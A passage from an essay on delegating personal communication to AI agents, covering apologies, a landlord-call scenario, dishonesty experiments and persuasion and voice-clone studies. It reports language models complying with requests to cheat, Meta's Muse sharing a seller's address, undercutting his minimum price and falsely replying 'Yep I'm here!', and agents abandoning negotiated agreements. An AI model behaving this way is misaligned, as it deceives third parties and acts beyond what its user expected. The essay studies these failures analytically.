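Seberger and colleagues also treated moments of hesitation as signs that something about the exchange was unsettled. People have a chance to hesitate when they read a draft before sending it, but may not when their agent is already talking. People who use agents might therefore report less unease in interviews, but that would be weak evidence that they had less to worry about.

### Scribes, greeting cards and advice from friends

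People have long used words written by others. Scribes wrote love letters for customers who could not write, shops sell cards with printed apologies, and mourners recite centuries-old prayers. Hardly anyone calls this insincere, so it may seem unfair to object when an AI writes the words.

In these cases, though, the recipient usually knows roughly what the sender contributed. A scribe's customer typically told him what to say, and her family knew that she couldn't write. The recipient of a greeting card knows that the sender didn't write the verse, and thanks her for remembering the occasion, choosing the card and perhaps adding a line by hand. Battisti accepts that apologies reuse familiar patterns and asks only that the ideas come from the speaker's own experience of the relationship. Borrowed words have long caused trouble when the sender hides who wrote them. In Edmond Rostand's play,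 Cyrano de Bergerac writes love letters to Roxane on another man's behalf, and she eventually discovers that she has been in love with their author.

This reply makes the view depend partly on custom. If everyone assumed that an AI had written the condolences they received, such messages would no longer mislead anyone. Defenders of the view can accept this, because the messages would then offer about as little consolation as a printed card. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that people already treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

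Advice from friends is a harder case for Battisti. He sees no problem if a friend helps Jamie by asking questions, and ChatGPT can do the same. But people also show friends their partner's messages and ask what to reply. Battisti thinks this raises the same problem as using ChatGPT this way, and that we should reconsider our tolerance of it. This is consistent, but many people would sooner give up his principle than stop asking their friends. He is more persuasive when he argues that a friend may be busy or may refuse, while an AI is always available and rarely objects, so people could come to outsource their apologies to AI far more often than they did to friends.

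### How much endorsement is enough

A principal can also endorse what an agent says. If Jamie reads a message, finds it exactly right and sends it, it seems odd to insist that it is someone else's. But endorsement comes in degrees, from close control to almost none:

1. The principal writes the message, and the AI corrects or translates it.
2. The two write it together over several drafts.
3. The AI writes it, and the principal approves every word.
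4. The principal decides what points to make, and the AI chooses the words as it speaks.
5. The principal sets a goal, and the AI decides what to say.

Almost nobody objects to using AI to correct a message. Battisti thinks translation may even strengthen the relationship of a couple who don't share a first language. A caller who types each sentence for a synthetic voice to read out keeps the same degree of control as someone who uses AI for correction or translation.

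Writing with a chatbot is more controversial. Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, argues that it can support authenticity if the person does it reflectively. In his version of the story, Jamie keeps refining the prompt and edits the output, and might in this way find words that would not have come otherwise. Lavazza also appeals to Kant's idea that an act has moral worth when a person does it out of duty, and thinks Jamie deserves credit for seeking help to do what duty requires.

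Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, replies that Kia can't tell which parts of the apology came from Jamie, or whether the relationship could survive without outside help. He would let the AI proofread the apology, for example by warning Jamie that Kia could misunderstand a sentence, but not co-author it. He answers the Kantian argument with the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. Jamie therefore owes Kia only the clumsy apology Jamie can manage alone, and perhaps an effort to get better at apologising.

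Battisti concedes that Kia might postpone her judgement and see whether Jamie learns from the experience. This seems right, and it brings the two philosophers' positions close together. If Jamie can explain a co-written apology a week later and has acted on it, Kia has better evidence than she would have from an unaided apology that Jamie has already forgotten. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* also treats the matter as one of degree, since its objection weakens the more the sender changes the text.

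*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) studied AI help with writing about gratitude, and 8% of participants raised concerns about authenticity or voice. The share was 10% among those who co-wrote with the AI and 5% among those who received "scaffolding" from it. One participant found the suggested text "more fake and inauthentic". Another 7% asked for control over when the AI appeared. These are small minorities of the writers, but the people they wanted to thank might judge the letters differently.

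Approving every word of an AI-drafted message is enough for a promise or a statement of fact, because the sender only has to know what she is committing herself to and mean it. It is less adequate for an apology, because recognising a good apology is easier than working out what one did wrong. A person can approve a moving sentence about the hurt she caused without having thought much about that hurt. She can partly make up for this by staying to answer questions about it herself.

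A principal can still make a promise through an agent that chooses the words during a call, if she has settled the terms. If she has set only a goal, the agent may choose the terms too, and she has not resolved to do anything in particular. Approving the call afterwards may bind her in law, but it works badly for an apology. Even if Ana listened to a recording the next day and agreed with every word, she would have to phone and say so, and that second call would be the real apology.

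### The verdict on the landlord call

On this view, Ana could have delegated most of the call. She wanted two more weeks, and it matters little who got them for her. Battisti suggests that AI help raises few concerns of this kind between a postal clerk and a customer, because their relationship is mainly practical. Many tenants and landlords have a similar relationship. The request also implied a promise to pay after the two weeks, and the agent could make that promise for her as long as she intended to keep it.

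The call became more personal when the agent mentioned Ana's illness. Telling someone that you have been ill, in the hope that he will be patient, is a small act of confiding in him. The landlord heard this in Ana's voice while she was doing something else. If Ana had given the agent permission to mention her illness, it would not have breached her privacy, but the landlord would still have responded to a personal appeal that she hadn't made. The agent could have avoided this by reporting, in a neutral voice, that Ana had asked it to tell him she had been ill, since an agent can deliver a report on someone's behalf.

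Ana had no duty to call the landlord herself if she barely knew him and this was her first late payment. If he had already given her extra time twice and she had broken her word, she owed him an apology as well as the rent, and she should have phoned him herself, even if she would have stumbled over the words and the agent would have been more likely to get her the two weeks. She should also have phoned him herself if he was a friend. Someone who finds phone calls unbearable could write in their own words instead.

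Both Ana and the provider are responsible for the landlord's false belief. Ana let the agent plead for her in a copy of her voice, and the provider built an agent that could turn a practical request into a personal appeal without checking with her. But if Ana owed the landlord an apology, only she could give it, and nothing the provider did could replace it.

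## Do people stay honest, and agents within their instructions, when a task is delegated?

In the landlord call, Ana had been ill. Suppose instead that she was well and had spent the rent on a holiday. She could phone the landlord and invent an illness, which many people would find hard. She could tell her agent to invent one, which may be a little easier. Or she could tell it to get the two weeks however it can, and never ask what it said.

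How well the existing rules cope with AI agents depends partly on how many people would use an agent to cheat, what those agents would then say, and whether agents stay within the instructions of people who don't want to cheat anyone. Researchers have measured honesty in the laboratory, and a botched sale of a computer keyboard shows how an agent can go further than its user intended.

### Cheating through a machine

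*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people do when a machine can cheat for them. The main tool is the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty in which a participant watches a die roll in private and reports the result. The experimenters pay one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a 6 earns 60. The stakes are tiny, but cheating at this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory.

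In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each result | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each of the six possible results | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose a set of past reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated, or always 6 | About 50% |
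| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest at nearly the same rates. About half delegated, whichever kind of machine they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the machine made cheating easier. People apparently did not seek out a way to cheat, though many cheated when the machine made it easy.

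The proposed explanation is that cheating makes people uncomfortable because they like to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to put the lie into words, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Even the explicit rules reduced honesty by about 20 percentage points, which Köbis and colleagues had not anticipated. Delegating the report may therefore weaken people's honesty even when they have to spell out the lie.

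The dial may exaggerate the effect. A setting marked "maximize profit" suggests that profit is a legitimate goal, and a person who sets the dial halfway may see this as a compromise between two aims. Köbis and colleagues changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got similar results, but the new labels still offer profit as an option.

Most people instruct their agents in ordinary sentences, so the third study is closer to how they use Muse or a dot. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, for both a human agent and a language model. Participants described about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40%. Both figures were far below the rate with the dial, and the study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they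 asked other people.

A further study used a tax instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than humans. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%.

### How often agents refuse to cheat

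The larger difference was in how often the agents followed instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents in the die-roll task and paid them more if they followed the instructions. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, people and OpenAI's GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In the tax study, the figures were 26% and 61%.

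Köbis and colleagues gave human agents instructions written for machines, and machines instructions written for people. The machines still complied and many of the people still refused, so the wording of the instructions does not explain the difference in compliance.

About 15 of every 100 die-roll instructions asked for full cheating, by the writers' own description. At those rates of compliance, human agents would carry out about 6 of the 15 and GPT-4 about 14. With GPT-4, more than twice as many lies would reach the other side, although the people giving the instructions were no less honest. This supports the earlier point that a secretary can refuse to pretend to be Ana, but it also shows that many secretaries might not, especially if refusing would lose them money.

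Köbis and colleagues then tried to reduce the models' dishonesty by adding one of three messages to their instructions. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The third was a flat prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the participant's instructions.

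Most of the messages reduced cheating, but few stopped it altogether. The prohibition at the end of the participant's instructions worked best. Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because somebody would have to foresee each kind of lie and write a ban for it. However, every outright prohibition they tested was specific to the task, so they did not test a general ban such as "never state anything false", which a provider could add to every call at almost no cost.

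The results for agents come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without added messages, Llama carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating at dice, and the other three carried out 98% when tested alongside it. Their makers have since released much more capable models, so these percentages should not be read as estimates for the agents people use at the end of 2026. It is also not safe to assume that newer models refuse more often, because the added messages had the largest effect on GPT-4, the oldest of the four. The findings about people will probably stay relevant longer, since they depend on how someone gives an instruction and hardly at all on which model receives it.

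### From dice to conversations

Reporting a die roll is a fair model for stating any fact that only the speaker can check. A seller who says a laptop's battery is fine is in much the same position, as is a tenant who says they were ill. Much of negotiation is different because it consists of statements that express a wish, such as "I was hoping for a bit longer", or that experienced bargainers often don't take literally, such as "that's my best offer".

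The die-roll task also has no listener. The landlord could ask Ana which hospital she was in, and he will still be her landlord if he finds out next month that she was at the beach. Those risks might keep her more honest than a stranger reporting die rolls for a few cents. But two weeks' grace on the rent is a much stronger temptation than 25 cents. We can't tell from the experiments which matters more.

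Köbis and colleagues point out that agents may also leave more evidence than human representatives. A user finds it harder to claim that she didn't know what was said on a call, at least if the app shows her a transcript and she opens it.

Somewhat reassuringly, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and the tax studies with written instructions said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. But reporting ten die rolls is easy, and people may be more willing to delegate a task they dread, such as phoning their landlord.

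In a supplementary experiment, participants could see how various agents had reported past die rolls and choose one to work for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This result is more worrying for companies that sell agents, because an agent advertised by its success rate with landlords might attract customers for the same reason, without any of them having to ask how it succeeded.

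### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. He had no wish to deceive anybody. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, uses Robb's screenshots to describe what happened one evening with the listing for a keyboard. A buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account replied, "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb learned only late that night that Muse had agreed to a price he called "lowball" and given out his address.

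In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority it already had. David Singleton, of the Muse team, wrote that in earlier cases like this one, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there.

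According to AP, Robb later found that he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. He also had trouble with another item, for which he had set a minimum price.

| Step | What Robb had permitted | What Robb expected | What Muse did |
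|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an offer for the keyboard | "Always allow" on his Marketplace profile | That it would ask him first | Agreed to a low price |
| Giving his address | The same permission, with the address in the profile | That it would ask him first | Gave it to the buyer |
| Answering the buyer at the door | Presumably, sending messages to buyers | Nothing, since he didn't know anyone was coming | Replied that he was there when he wasn't |
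| Discussing the price of the other item | Offers at or above his minimum | That it would keep to the minimum | Apparently suggested he would take $100 less |

The address setting did not match Robb's understanding of it. People put a pickup address on a sales profile so that buyers can find them, and a friend helping with the sale would also have shared it. But the friend would have told Robb that someone was coming at nine. In agency-law terms, Robb had given Muse express authority to share the address, and most of the harm came from Muse doing so without telling him.

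"Yep I'm here!" is a different kind of failure, because "always allow" gave permission to send messages, but hardly to send false ones. Muse told Robb that the message was an auto-reply and said it was at fault. A model's account of its own mistakes is poor evidence of their cause, so it remains unclear whether the model composed the sentence or the software sent it automatically. Either way, the buyer waited another 11 minutes for a man who did not know he was there.

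The failure involving the $100 is the simplest. Robb had named a figure and Muse apparently went below it, so a misunderstanding about permissions can't explain it. The error is hard to repair because a buyer who has heard that the seller will take less is unlikely to forget it. Meta acknowledged the error to AP without further comment.

Robb makes his living from technology content and had some reason to publicise a good story. Neither AP nor Constantin quotes the buyer. But Meta contacted Robb about what had gone wrong and conceded the pricing error. The case is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it does not show how often they do.

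Meta had anticipated the problem. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes permissions that a user can limit to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Like Tomašev and colleagues, Meta's executives worried that users would approve requests by reflex, so they designed Muse to ask before sensitive actions and to proceed with lower-risk ones the user had already authorised. The compromise is sensible, but it failed for Robb on an action most people would call sensitive, sending a stranger to someone's home at night.

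A similar dispute arose over private messages. According to AP, the columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including his messages, though he hadn't given it that access. A Meta spokesman replied that a user would have had to turn on both an Apple security setting and a Messages connector. Aten said he had granted neither. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without records of what the software did. In October Apple announced new controls on what agents can reach on its computers, citing access without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

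### Regret after a task that went well

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) suggest in *Assistant or Actor?* that Robb might have had something to complain about even if he had been at home and the buyer had paid a fair price. They use the term "delegation regret" for what users feel when an agent has made no mistake but has done something they would not have authorised.

They watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks:

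- finding a tuition deadline in a folder of documents
- writing to a professor and sending the email
- comparing three internship offers
- planning two busy days
- checking that an assignment was ready to submit

After each task, the students rated seven things from 1 to 5, including their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

Students' trust in the agent depended on the task. They gave it wide freedom to search and plan, but for the email their trust fell to an average of 3.10, and their wish for the agent to ask first rose to 4.65. Checking the assignment did not cause the same reaction, although the stakes were higher. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people mainly withdraw trust when an action can't be undone and others will see it. Students consistently felt regret when the agent acted without showing a preview, even when they rated the result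 a success.

This fits the keyboard sale well, because nobody can take back an address. The study has weaknesses, though. Only the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so something else about emailing a professor might explain the result. The email came from a test account, and the documents were invented. The task also told students to have the email sent, so strictly speaking they had authorised it, but they still wanted to see it first. Some of their regret may therefore have been about the experimenters' instructions.

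But users outside a laboratory also often ask for a result, such as selling a keyboard, and object to one of the steps that lead to it. Most people see "sell this for me" and "invite someone to my home tonight" as separate permissions, even if one setting covers both.

### What people would let an agent reveal

An agent has to decide how much to tell, as well as when to ask. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people set different limits for an AI than for a human. Each of their 169 American participants took the role of sender, recipient or subject of a piece of private information. For half the participants, the sender wrote the message, and for the other half, the sender's AI agent wrote and sent it automatically.

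Each participant judged ten situations, drawn from a pool of 60 in which sharing the information would normally break a privacy norm. For each situation, they accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one situation, someone tells a mutual friend about a woman who has survived violence from a partner. The mildest version mentions only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version includes her name, her morning jogs in the park and the name of the organisation whose meeting she attended.

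Using an AI did not make people less accepting overall, and it did not make them stricter about detail. It made them stricter about identification. The contrast was sharpest when senders shared news about themselves. If they wrote the message in person, adding their name made no detectable difference to whether they found it acceptable. If an agent wrote it, acceptance fell as the message became more identifying. (On the log-odds scale that Guo and colleagues used, the slope was 0.12 for a person, too close to zero to count, and about −0.87 for an agent.)

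Responses also differed by role. In an exploratory analysis, recipients of a sender's own news were 28 to 30 percentage points less likely to accept a fully identifying message if an AI sent it. When the news was about somebody else, the drop was 13 to 15 points, and recipients became more willing to accept detailed messages that named nobody. Guo and colleagues found no significant shift in any version among the people the news was about. That makes sense, because a message revealing a woman's therapy appointment exposes the same secret whether her friend or an AI wrote it.

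These are judgements about imagined messages, and people may react differently when a real agent has told a real colleague. They are still relevant to the landlord call, because people trusted agents less when the person was identified. The landlord knew that the illness was Ana's. An agent calling on behalf of a named person can leave out details, but it can't make her anonymous.

A better default setting would not solve this. Even two participants with the same role and situation agreed on only 59% of the messages, compared with the 50% expected by chance. No participant applied the same limit every time. An agent that followed the average person's preferences about illness would often be wrong about Ana's, so there is little substitute for asking her.

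### Agents that forget what they agreed

An agent that shares nothing it shouldn't can still fail its user by agreeing to one thing and doing another. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests how well language models coordinate when they negotiate. Two agents each have a budget and some private projects, which earn points for particular mixtures of resources, such as 50 points for three units of wood and two of stone. Both buy from the same limited supply. Each can send up to five messages before they buy, but neither sees what the other is buying. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither scores any points. Each game has four rounds.

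Yao and colleagues ran 720 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only situations that every model could solve alone when it had all the information, so the difficulty lay in the negotiation. When the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs that could talk achieved 63% of the best possible joint score, compared with 18% for pairs that could not.

Yet the agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. In 41.7% of those failed rounds, an agent had abandoned an apparent agreement about who would take what. Sometimes it proposed a split, then worked out its purchases from scratch, ignoring its own proposal. In other cases it proposed a plan, the other side accepted, and it switched to one that paid it more. Showing each agent the other's projects made failed rounds rarer, but agents abandoned agreements almost as often (14.8% of rounds before and 13.8% after).

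These percentages are rough because another language model identified the abandoned agreements, and its labels matched those of human annotators only moderately well. Yao and colleagues also can't yet tell whether an agent forgot an agreement or broke it for gain, and they did not test the companies' strongest models.

The study is framed as a test of whether agents can represent people faithfully, but no people took part. Points stand in for what a user wants, and the agents mostly lost track of the agreement with the other side. That is still a problem for the user. For example, Ana's agent might promise her landlord payment on the fifteenth, then schedule the transfer for the twentieth because that leaves more in her account. The agent would have served her wish for more time, but she would have broken a promise she may not know about, and the landlord would probably call it a lie.

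### Who is responsible for a lie that nobody ordered

In the die-roll experiments, people who gave dishonest instructions usually stood to gain. Robb never asked Muse to tell the buyer that he was there. People disagree about who is responsible when an agent with a loosely worded goal says something false.

The case for blaming the principal is that she set the goal and takes the benefit. If a vague instruction excused her, she would also have a reason to keep her instructions vague, and the dial experiment suggests that many people would use that excuse. Kolt quotes a similar warning that people could escape liability by failing to control their programs. A tenant who tells her agent to get two weeks "whatever it takes" can guess that it might deceive someone to get them.

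But this argument depends on her being able to guess. Robb gained nothing from telling a buyer that he was at the door, and he got a bad rating for it. It would be harsh to hold him responsible for a lie that no sensible seller would want, when he had only turned on an advertised feature.

The provider designs the interface, and in the first study honesty was 75% with one interface and 15% with another. The provider also chooses how the model is likely to fill gaps in an instruction, and it can see a failure recur across thousands of users who each see it once. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret them. Only providers can act on that advice. But making the provider solely responsible would give dishonest users another way to avoid blame, as the dial did, because they could get the lie they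 wanted and refer the landlord's complaint to Meta.

Responsibility could be shared. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the die-roll experiments, extends this idea to machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary quotes him on the need to confront what it means to "share moral responsibility with machines". But a machine can't compensate the buyer or feel guilty about what happened to him, so nobody bears the blame assigned to it. The user and the company have to share responsibility between them. Even then, each may blame the other, much as Singleton pointed to users' instructions and Robb to Muse's failure to ask him before the buyer arrived.

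They need not divide the blame like a restaurant bill. Each can be fully responsible for their own part, and how large that part is depends on what they could foresee and prevent:

- A user who asks for a lie is responsible for it, and so is a provider whose agent tells it without objection.
- If she sets a goal that an agent could easily pursue by lying, and doesn't rule lying out, both have been careless.
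- If the agent says something false that she had no reason to expect, the fault is the provider's.

Once the user learns of the lie, she is the person best placed to correct it, because she knows the truth and the recipient knows her. If Ana reads in a transcript that her agent invented an operation, and she keeps the two weeks without saying anything, she becomes responsible for the lie. She should also correct it herself. Muse had already sent the keyboard buyer an apology from Robb's account, but the buyer could learn very little from it about whether Robb was sorry.

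### The experiment still to run

None of these studies examined people delegating a real conversation to a current agent. Köbis and colleagues measured honesty in tasks that involved no conversation, Yao and colleagues used conversations with no human participants, and the students' emails were not sent to anyone. The keyboard sale had a real buyer, but it is a single case, with no comparison to what Robb would have written himself.

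A better experiment could use second-hand goods and real money. Each seller would have an item with a fault that the experimenters knew about, such as a laptop whose battery lasts an hour. The experimenters would randomly assign sellers to talk to the buyer themselves, send a human representative, or send an AI agent. They would keep the sellers' instructions and the full conversations, so they could distinguish lies the seller had asked for from lies the agent had made up. They would also show sellers the transcript before the money changed hands, to see how many corrected a false statement that had worked in their favour.

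The buyers' honesty needs measuring too. If the experimenters set each buyer's budget, they can check a claim like "I can't go above $60". People might lie more readily to a machine than to a person, either because there is nobody to hurt or because they expect it to lie to them. To test this, the experimenters would need some buyers to deal with an agent that doesn't say it is an AI, which is what the landlord could complain about. They could ask all buyers beforehand to accept that they might be talking to an AI, but that warning could change how the buyers listen and what they say.

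## Does a voice or a face add to an AI's influence, and do warnings help?

Ana's agent told the landlord nothing false about her health. If it manipulated him, the fault must lie in how it influenced him. A speech model can detect a pause and change its voice in response, which a text chatbot can't do. Suppose that when the landlord hesitated, the agent had only lowered its pitch and slowed down, without mentioning the illness, and he had then agreed. Philosophers who write about manipulation would disagree about whether this was wrong.

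### Hidden, bypassing or careless

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a well-known account of manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI and defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective.

By that wording, the change of pitch may not count as manipulation, because the landlord knows the caller's objective, which is to get two more weeks. A broader version of the account would also cover the method, which he doesn't know because nobody has told him that a machine is timing his pauses. But under that version, an announcement at the start of the call ("I adjust my voice to how you respond") would end the manipulation, even if the voice still affected him exactly as before. The account also doesn't easily explain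 open manipulation. A mother who says "after all I've done for you" hides nothing, and her son may still feel manipulated.

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons to consider. A lower pitch gives the landlord no reason to wait for the rent. But everyone has to speak in some tone, and slower speech might help him think, especially on a bad line. Whether the voice manipulated him depends on whether he agreed because he had time to consider the request or because the voice soothed him, and he may not know which. On this account, mentioning the illness is less objectionable than lowering the pitch, because an illness is a real reason for a late payment. Ana, whose secret it was, would probably object more to the mention of the illness.

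The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether his method shows other people their reasons for acting. He may use a good argument, but only because it works. Software doesn't care about anything, so to apply this account to an agent, we have to ask what its makers rewarded. If they trained the model on which tones of voice got people to agree, the change of pitch was careless, however gentle it sounded. If they trained it to treat a pause as a sign of an unanswered question, the agent might have responded to the same hesitation by asking the landlord whether he wanted to know when the money would arrive, which would have helped him decide.

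An obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it covers too much, since a man who buys a good suit for a job interview is also trying to influence someone without giving her reasons. Klenk's defenders can accept that some manipulation is trivial. I think his account is the most useful of the three for agents that adapt as they talk, because an auditor can inspect a provider's training target but not the landlord's thoughts. It also explains how the same words can be pleading from Ana and manipulation from her agent. Ana is answering the landlord's doubt if she mentions her illness because she thinks he doubts she will pay, but she is as careless as her agent if she mentions it because sick people get their way.

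### What text achieves on its own

An AI agent can change people's minds through text alone. The benchmark for text comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. Roughly two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

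The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to supply information and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to reframe the issue in moral terms, or to use the patient, sympathetic questioning of "deep canvassing", worked less well than the plain instruction to persuade. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

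That study had no human persuaders for comparison, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against elite debaters, professional fundraisers and ordinary people. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than the fundraisers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. When the fundraisers and Anthropic's Claude each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, Claude raised about 15 pence more per person.

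The reason seems to be speed. The AI systems answered at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over debaters they had coached disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7). Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

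This matters for phone calls because speech slows everyone down. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, the AI's average message would take two minutes to say, and few landlords would sit through it. A human caller can talk just as fast, so an agent may lose much of its advantage over people when it speaks instead of writing. This isn't very reassuring, though, because even at the debaters' pace the AI was as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and most tenants don't have that skill.

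Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. The idea of bypassed judgement doesn't fit these results well, because participants were using their judgement, though on facts that might be wrong. Klenk's account fits better, because tuning a system only for effect does not favour true claims over false ones.

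The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. This would matter to a political campaign, but a tenant only needs the landlord to stay persuaded long enough to agree. All the participants had volunteered, and half the political conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, which is probably longer than a conversation about late rent would last.

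### Whether people can hear a clone

A voice might add to an AI's influence by making people think they are talking to a human, or to a particular person. Two studies from 2025 tested how well voice clones pass for real people.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played listeners single sentences from 40 real speakers, from clones of those speakers, and from synthetic voices that copied nobody. When all three were mixed, listeners judged 72% of the real voices to be human, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic synthetic voices. Another group heard only real voices and clones, and could not reliably tell them apart. They judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. These figures were lower apparently because listeners became more suspicious of every voice when they had no obvious fakes for comparison.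 The test slightly disadvantaged the real voices, because Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths from every recording and chosen real ones without stumbles.

People often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker's. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips were of two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just agreeing to everything. Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They recognised clones as AI 60.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

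Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which suggests that a real conversation might give a clone away more often. But these listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, and a man answering his phone isn't listening for that. The landlord also knows Ana's voice, while they were judging strangers. Familiarity could help him notice a flaw or make him fill in what is missing. Both studies used cheap cloning tools from about two years ago, so listeners today probably do no better.

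A face may even make a fake easier to detect. Barrington and colleagues cite work on fabricated political speeches that found people were right at least 80% of the time when they watched the video with sound, and less often when they heard only the audio.

### How far people trust a synthetic voice

Lavan and colleagues also asked listeners to rate how trustworthy each voice sounded, from 0 to 100, before telling them that some were synthetic. The generic synthetic voices scored 57.9, against 53.8 for the real ones. The voice clones' lead was smaller, 58.9 to 57.1, and could be due to chance. Listeners also rated both kinds of synthetic voice as more dominant than the human voices. So a voice can sound trustworthy without passing as human, and an agent that introduces itself as an AI might keep that advantage.

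A provider could go further and fit the voice to the listener. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, recorded German participants and had each rate about 100 other people's voices. Participants tended to like and trust a voice slightly more if it resembled their own. The typical correlation was about 0.15, so resemblance accounted for only about 2% of the differences in a person's ratings. The effect was stronger among the closest matches.

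Jaggy and colleagues used human recordings, so nobody yet knows whether a synthetic voice made to resemble the listener's would have the same effect. This would be easy to try, because a phone agent hears the other person within seconds and modern cloning needs very little speech. The landlord would not know why he liked the caller, so on the hidden-influence account, imitating his voice would be more clearly wrong than changing the pitch.

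Ratings of a voice reading one sentence are weak evidence of whether listeners would agree to a request. To find out whether voice adds influence, researchers have to let people talk to the same AI through different media and measure what changes.

### "Future You" and its groups of 23

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether a voice or a face adds to an AI's influence. Its chatbot plays the user thirty years older. Participants described their lives and hopes, uploaded a photograph, and then talked with their future self for seven to ten minutes. One group talked by text, another heard a clone of their own voice, and a third saw their aged face speaking in that voice. A control group talked to a neutral voice unrelated to them.

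The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system (p = 0.711) or how persuasive they found it (p = 0.199). Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters far more than its form. But the lack of a significant difference could also mean that the study was too small to find one.

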